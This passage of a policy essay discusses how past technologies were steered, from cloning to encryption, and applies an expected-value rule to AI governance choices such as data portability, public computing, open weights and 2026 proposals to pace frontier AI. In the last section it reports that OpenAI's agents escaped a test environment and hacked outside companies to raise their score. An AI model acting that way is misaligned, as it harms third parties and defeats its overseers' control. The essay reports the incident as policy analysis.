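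One drawback of this advice is that small, flexible systems often lack economies of scale. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge said little about who should take part in these decisions or how people with less power could influence them.

### What past steering achieved

People who try to steer a technology may want to stop it, delay it, limit its spread or change its form. The table describes six attempts.

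| Technology | What steering achieved | Substitutes | Rivalry | How easily others could see violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Stopped it so far | Good: other fertility treatments | Weak | Poorly: a clinic could work in secret |
| Nuclear weapons | Limited their spread to nine countries | Partial: protection by an ally | Intense | Well for tests, less well for secret factories |
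| Supersonic airliners | Kept them mostly to ocean routes | Good: ordinary jets | Strong at first, between governments | Very well: people below hear the boom |
| Strong encryption in the 1990s | Delayed its use outside the United States | Poor: little else protects data sent online | Strong, between software companies | Very poorly: anyone can copy a program |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Nearly stopped farmers growing them, but not imports | Good: conventional seed | Moderate, mainly over trade | Well: laboratories can test plants |
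| Renewable energy | Changed how countries generate electricity | Good: coal and gas, which were cheaper at first | Strong, between manufacturers | Not an issue: subsidies reward measured output |

Nobody has verifiably cloned a human being, although scientists announced the first cloned sheep in 1997 and the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018. People probably overestimate how much the laws against human cloning have prevented it. Few people want a clone badly enough to try, and a determined researcher can evade rules like these. In November 2018, for example, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had secretly edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls.

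In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Treaties, inspections and alliances helped keep the number far lower. But Kennedy was arguing for a test ban at the time, so his warning is not a neutral estimate of what would have happened without one.

Supersonic airliners are a doubtful example of successfully steering a technology. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's design in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flights over American land in 1973. But Concorde, the British and French airliner, used far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, so most airlines would probably have rejected such aircraft anyway. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

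The encryption controls did the least to achieve their aim. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, so Netscape gave most foreign users a browser with 40-bit keys instead of 128-bit ones. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of the weaker keys in eight days using idle computers. Meanwhile, PGP, an American encryption program, had spread abroad, and its supporters printed the code in a book, which they could legally export. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000. Fifteen years later, researchers found that many websites still accepted weakened keys, which attackers could exploit.

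Europe's policy on genetically modified crops worked better, partly because farmers had good alternatives. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and in 2015 it let member countries ban growing them. EU farmers now grow only one, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. But Europe still imports large amounts of genetically modified soya for animal feed, so the policy changed European farming much more than the world's use of the technology.

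Subsidies for renewable energy worked differently because they used increasing returns. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time total production doubled. At that rate, a panel costs about 11% of its original price after ten doublings (0.8¹⁰). Countries such as Germany paid for some of the early, expensive doublings, and cheap panels then spread to countries that had never agreed to any policy.

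In these cases, people stopped a technology only where it had good substitutes. Where rivalry was intense, limiting a technology's spread worked better than trying to stop it, but only when others could detect violations. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping its spread afterwards, because other countries can copy a technology that already exists. Encryption fits this argument well, but nuclear weapons fit it less well because a country that has the design still needs uranium or plutonium that is hard to make.

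Different parts of AI resemble different earlier technologies. Companies compete intensely to train the most capable models in huge data centres that others can detect, which is somewhat like the situation with nuclear weapons. A published model is more like an encryption program, because it is a file that anyone can copy.

### Choosing examples without looking at the ending

Six famous cases cannot show how often attempts to steer technology succeed. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas describes a surprising number of promising technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many people at the time thought they were inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases but warns that many need further study.

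Such a list is a good answer to anyone who thinks restraint is impossible. It can't give a success rate, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. 160 successes would be a rate of 80% if people had made 200 attempts at restraint, but 8% if they had made 2,000. Some technologies on such a list may also have failed for reasons unrelated to restraint, as supersonic airliners perhaps did.

A list of technologies that arrived despite opposition is biased in the opposite direction from a list of technologies that were restrained. Barnett and colleagues support their case for inevitability mostly with inventions that succeeded. Whoever compiles either kind of list knows how each case ended before choosing it, so the examples can make either restraint or its failure look normal.

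A fairer method is to take every restriction that one body adopted at one time and see what happened to each. The Hague peace conference of 1899, for example, adopted three declarations against particular weapons. The first banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, and countries were bombing from the air by 1911. The second banned shells that spread poison gas, and armies used gas on a large scale in the First World War. The third banned bullets that expand in the body, and armies have mostly kept to it. Three cases are very few, but nobody picked them for their results.

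### A rule for deciding whether to act

When it is unclear whether an outcome is inevitable, an effort to improve it is worth making if p × d × V is greater than C. Here p is the chance that the outcome is still open, d is how much the effort would raise the probability of the better outcome if the outcome is open, V is how much more the better outcome is worth than the worse one, and C is the value of what is given up to make the effort.

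Suppose a campaign for a new law would cost 3 units and, if the outcome is open, would raise the chance of a result worth 100 units by ten percentage points. If p is the probability that the outcome is open, the expected benefit is p × 0.1 × 100, or 10p, so the campaign is worthwhile only if p is above 0.3. If p is 0.5, the campaign gains a net 2 units on average, and if p is 0.2, it loses 1.

Hindsight bias could easily reverse this decision. Suppose p is really 0.4, so the odds that the outcome is fixed are 1.5 (0.6/0.4). In Fischhoff's first experiment, reading about an outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. If knowing how the web turned out leads someone to double the odds that AI's course is fixed, from 1.5 to 3, they will put p at only 0.25. The campaign will then seem to lose half a unit, when it would really gain 1. Fischhoff did not test beliefs about AI, so this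 example shows only that an error of that size would be enough to reverse the decision.

Overestimating the chance that an outcome is still open can also lead to a loss. A person who thinks p is 0.5 when it is really 0.2 will spend 3 units to get 2. People can also easily confuse p with d. A national government may be able to influence an open outcome that a single programmer can hardly affect, so the same p can justify action by the government but not by the programmer.

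The rule can also help with Collingridge's question of when to act. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Maas, applies Collingridge's dilemma to global AI governance, where acting early is easier but more uncertain, while waiting brings clarity but makes action harder. Suppose p is 0.4 and, after a year, everyone will know whether the outcome is open.

| Plan | Calculation | Average gain |
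|---|---|---|
| Act now at a cost of 3 | 0.4 × 10 − 3 | 1.0 |
| Wait, then act if the outcome is open, at a cost of 6 | 0.4 × (10 − 6) | 1.6 |
| Wait, but the later cost is 8 | 0.4 × (10 − 8) | 0.8 |
| Spend 0.5 now to keep the later cost at 3, then wait | 0.4 × (10 − 3) − 0.5 | 2.3 |

Waiting is better than acting now if acting later would cost less than 7.5. The last plan is best because it cheaply preserves the ability to act, as Collingridge recommended. The example assumes that the delay does no harm and that a year settles the question, and neither assumption is safe with AI.

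### When people disagree about which outcome is better

The calculation becomes harder when people dispute whether V is positive or negative, as they do with distributed AI. Suppose there is a 60% chance that spreading control of the most capable models would do 100 units of good, and a 40% chance that it would do 100 units of harm. On average, V is 20. Even if the outcome is certainly open, the same campaign would cost 3 and bring an expected benefit of 2. A campaign against spreading control would be worse, because its expected benefit would be negative.

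It may then be better to gather evidence first. If p is 0.5 and a study could reveal whether spreading control is good or bad, people could then campaign for the right side and gain 2 units on average, so the study would be worth up to 2 units. Tests of whether published models help attackers more than defenders are valuable in this way.

But part of the disagreement is about values, which no study can settle. Some people would accept more danger for more freedom. Averaging their V with everyone else's would hide a political decision inside a calculation. Giving each layer its own V narrows the dispute.

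### Recording the choice in advance

Written forecasts let people check these numbers later, even if the result still seems obvious in hindsight. The most useful record is a pair of forecasts, one assuming a government adopts a policy and one assuming it doesn't. If a forecaster gives a good outcome a 36% chance with the policy and 30% without it, the difference of 0.06 is an estimate of p × d. With V at 100, the policy would be worth up to 6 units. People need a long series of results, not just one, to tell whether such forecasts are right.

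The experiments on hindsight bias suggest describing two or three rival outcomes and how each could come about. A forecaster considering personal context in 2030 might give a 50% chance that people can export only part of an assistant's memories, a 30% chance that they can export everything but few do, and a 20% chance that most people keep these memories with an independent service. The numbers are only illustrative, but dividing the probability this way keeps any one outcome from looking certain.

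Finally, people can name the event after which a choice becomes costly to undo, and so avoid letting the deadline pass unnoticed.

| Choice | Forecast to record | Event after which the choice is costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data between assistants | How many people will switch and take usable memories with them by the end of 2028 | Most users have years of memories with one company |
| Public computing | How much of a machine's time will go to training models that others can use | The government signs contracts for chips and power |
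| Publishing weights | How quickly outsiders will remove a model's safeguards | Someone downloads the weights |
| Slowing the frontier | How many months a rule will delay AI that fully automates AI research | AI systems do most of the work of building their successors |

### Moving data and connecting services

A portability rule lets people take their data to another company, and an interoperability rule requires services to work together. Since 2003, American mobile customers have been able to keep their numbers when they change companies. From January 2027, European law will forbid cloud providers from charging customers for switching. An AI assistant's memories are more complicated than a phone number, but companies could agree on a common format much more easily now than after each has built ten years of products around its own.

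A rule that comes late may change little, as the European requirement that WhatsApp connect with other messaging services shows. The first two services to connect, both small, were not ready until November 2025, 20 months after the requirement took effect. Signal, a more serious rival, declined to take part because of its privacy standards. So far, the law has done little to change which apps people use to talk to one another.

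The main objection to portability is that data that is easier to move is easier to steal or misuse. Facebook once let outside apps collect information about their users' friends. One app gathered data on up to 87 million people, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica then used it. An assistant's full memory of a user would reveal far more. A waiting period and identity checks before each transfer would reduce the danger. Letting only approved companies receive the data would make users safer still, but it would give whoever approved them a new kind of power.

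Portability would spread control over personal context, but it wouldn't guarantee many competitors, because people could also use it to leave small companies for the market leader. It is still attractive because it costs little and a government can reverse it. A rule that cost 0.5 units instead of 3, with d and V unchanged, would be worth adopting whenever p was above 0.05.

### Publicly owned computing

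A government can also buy computers and share them among universities, small companies and public bodies. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run used 40% of that capacity, the run could carry out about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, but nobody else could use the machine during that time. That is about a sixth of 10²⁶ operations, the ceiling that Kaplan gives for most of the 2026 Claude models, and several times what Marin's planned model needs.

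The main objection to public machines is their cost. They also have most of Collingridge's signs of inflexibility, and their chips can become outdated within a few years. A government could instead give researchers vouchers to rent computing from private companies. Vouchers are easier to cancel, but they leave the same few companies in control of the machines and may buy less computing when chips are scarce.

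Public computing would spread control over the training of useful models but would do little to change who trains the most capable ones. It would also give officials influence over who gets to train. An independent body that published its decisions could limit favouritism, and researchers would be freer if they could use more than one public machine.

### Publishing model weights

Kimi K3's strong performance in July 2026 set off a dispute among American companies. It prompted Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the success of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The signatories argue that relying on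 a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and weakens competition (quoted in Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

Anthropic did not sign. Amodei denied wanting a ban or trying to protect Anthropic's closed models from competition. In its reply, Anthropic called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It worries that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years. Both sides have commercial interests, since open-weight models compete with Anthropic's and give more people a reason to buy or rent Nvidia's chips.

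The main objection to publishing weights is that nobody can undo it, whereas a developer that keeps them private can still publish them later. When the sign of V is uncertain, this is a good reason to test first. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's alternative is to give vetted organisations early access, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Delay also has drawbacks. If every developer of open models held its weights back for six more months, the gap between open and closed models would grow from about three months to about nine, and users would depend more on closed companies in the meantime. Compulsory tests would take a larger share of a small developer's income than of a large one's, and foreign developers might ignore them. If the tests applied only to models with dangerous abilities and the government paid for small developers, those developers would avoid much of the expense.

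Publishing weights spreads control, and compulsory testing would concentrate it somewhat. The companies also disagree about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The letter defends it as a normal technique, while Anthropic wants to stop industrial-scale distillation. A strict limit would probably concentrate control, because distillation helps developers with less money catch up.

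### The 2026 proposals to slow the frontier

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to get a better score. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training, and that Altman later said companies might have to pace AI development. A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. Their request is close to the last plan in the table of costs, a step that requires fairly little and keeps a later choice available.

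In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company still has the same reason to rush as before, because a rival that breaks the accord faces no penalty.

Amodei (2026) therefore proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous models. It would also impose a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for requiring companies to prove their safeguards before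 crossing each limit. Congress had passed no such law by early December (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the waiting period would help but is too short. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. If full automation would otherwise arrive a year after the rule began, researchers would have about 17% more time to prepare. A 14-day version, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would gain about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. These figures are medians from the group's own model and are very uncertain.

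Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China, because he thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first. They disagree about d as well as about the danger. An American pause could gain years if China agreed to slow down too. Otherwise, a long pause might mainly change who builds powerful AI first.

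Another objection is that the rules would favour large companies. Sacks argues that big developers can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company earning $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its income on it, while one earning $50 million would spend 20%. How strong this objection is depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, so a high threshold could exempt nearly all small developers, though it would also miss any dangerous models below it.

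Sacks would rely on product liability instead (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei says that companies should face both liability and regulation, and that neither is enough alone (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He is right that liability has a limit. A company worth $100 billion cannot pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit makes it take account of at most a tenth of the harm.

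Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Amodei's first plan would benefit Anthropic and let the industry regulate itself. He compared its evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron, and predicted that they would either depend on the industry's money or leave to work for it. He noted that banks have supervisors in their offices only because governments require it. In November Amodei proposed making evaluators compulsory too, which answers part of this objection. A law would still need to specify who pays the evaluators and prevent the companies from choosing them.

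The waiting period might spread control slightly, because it would slow the leader's use of its best model to build the next one, and rivals with weaker models might face no such limit. Licences and expensive tests would have the opposite effect. The power to block models would concentrate some control in the government.

An international agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side sent inspectors to check the other. Inspectors could count missiles, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are running an existing model for customers or training a new one. The missile treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking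 it.
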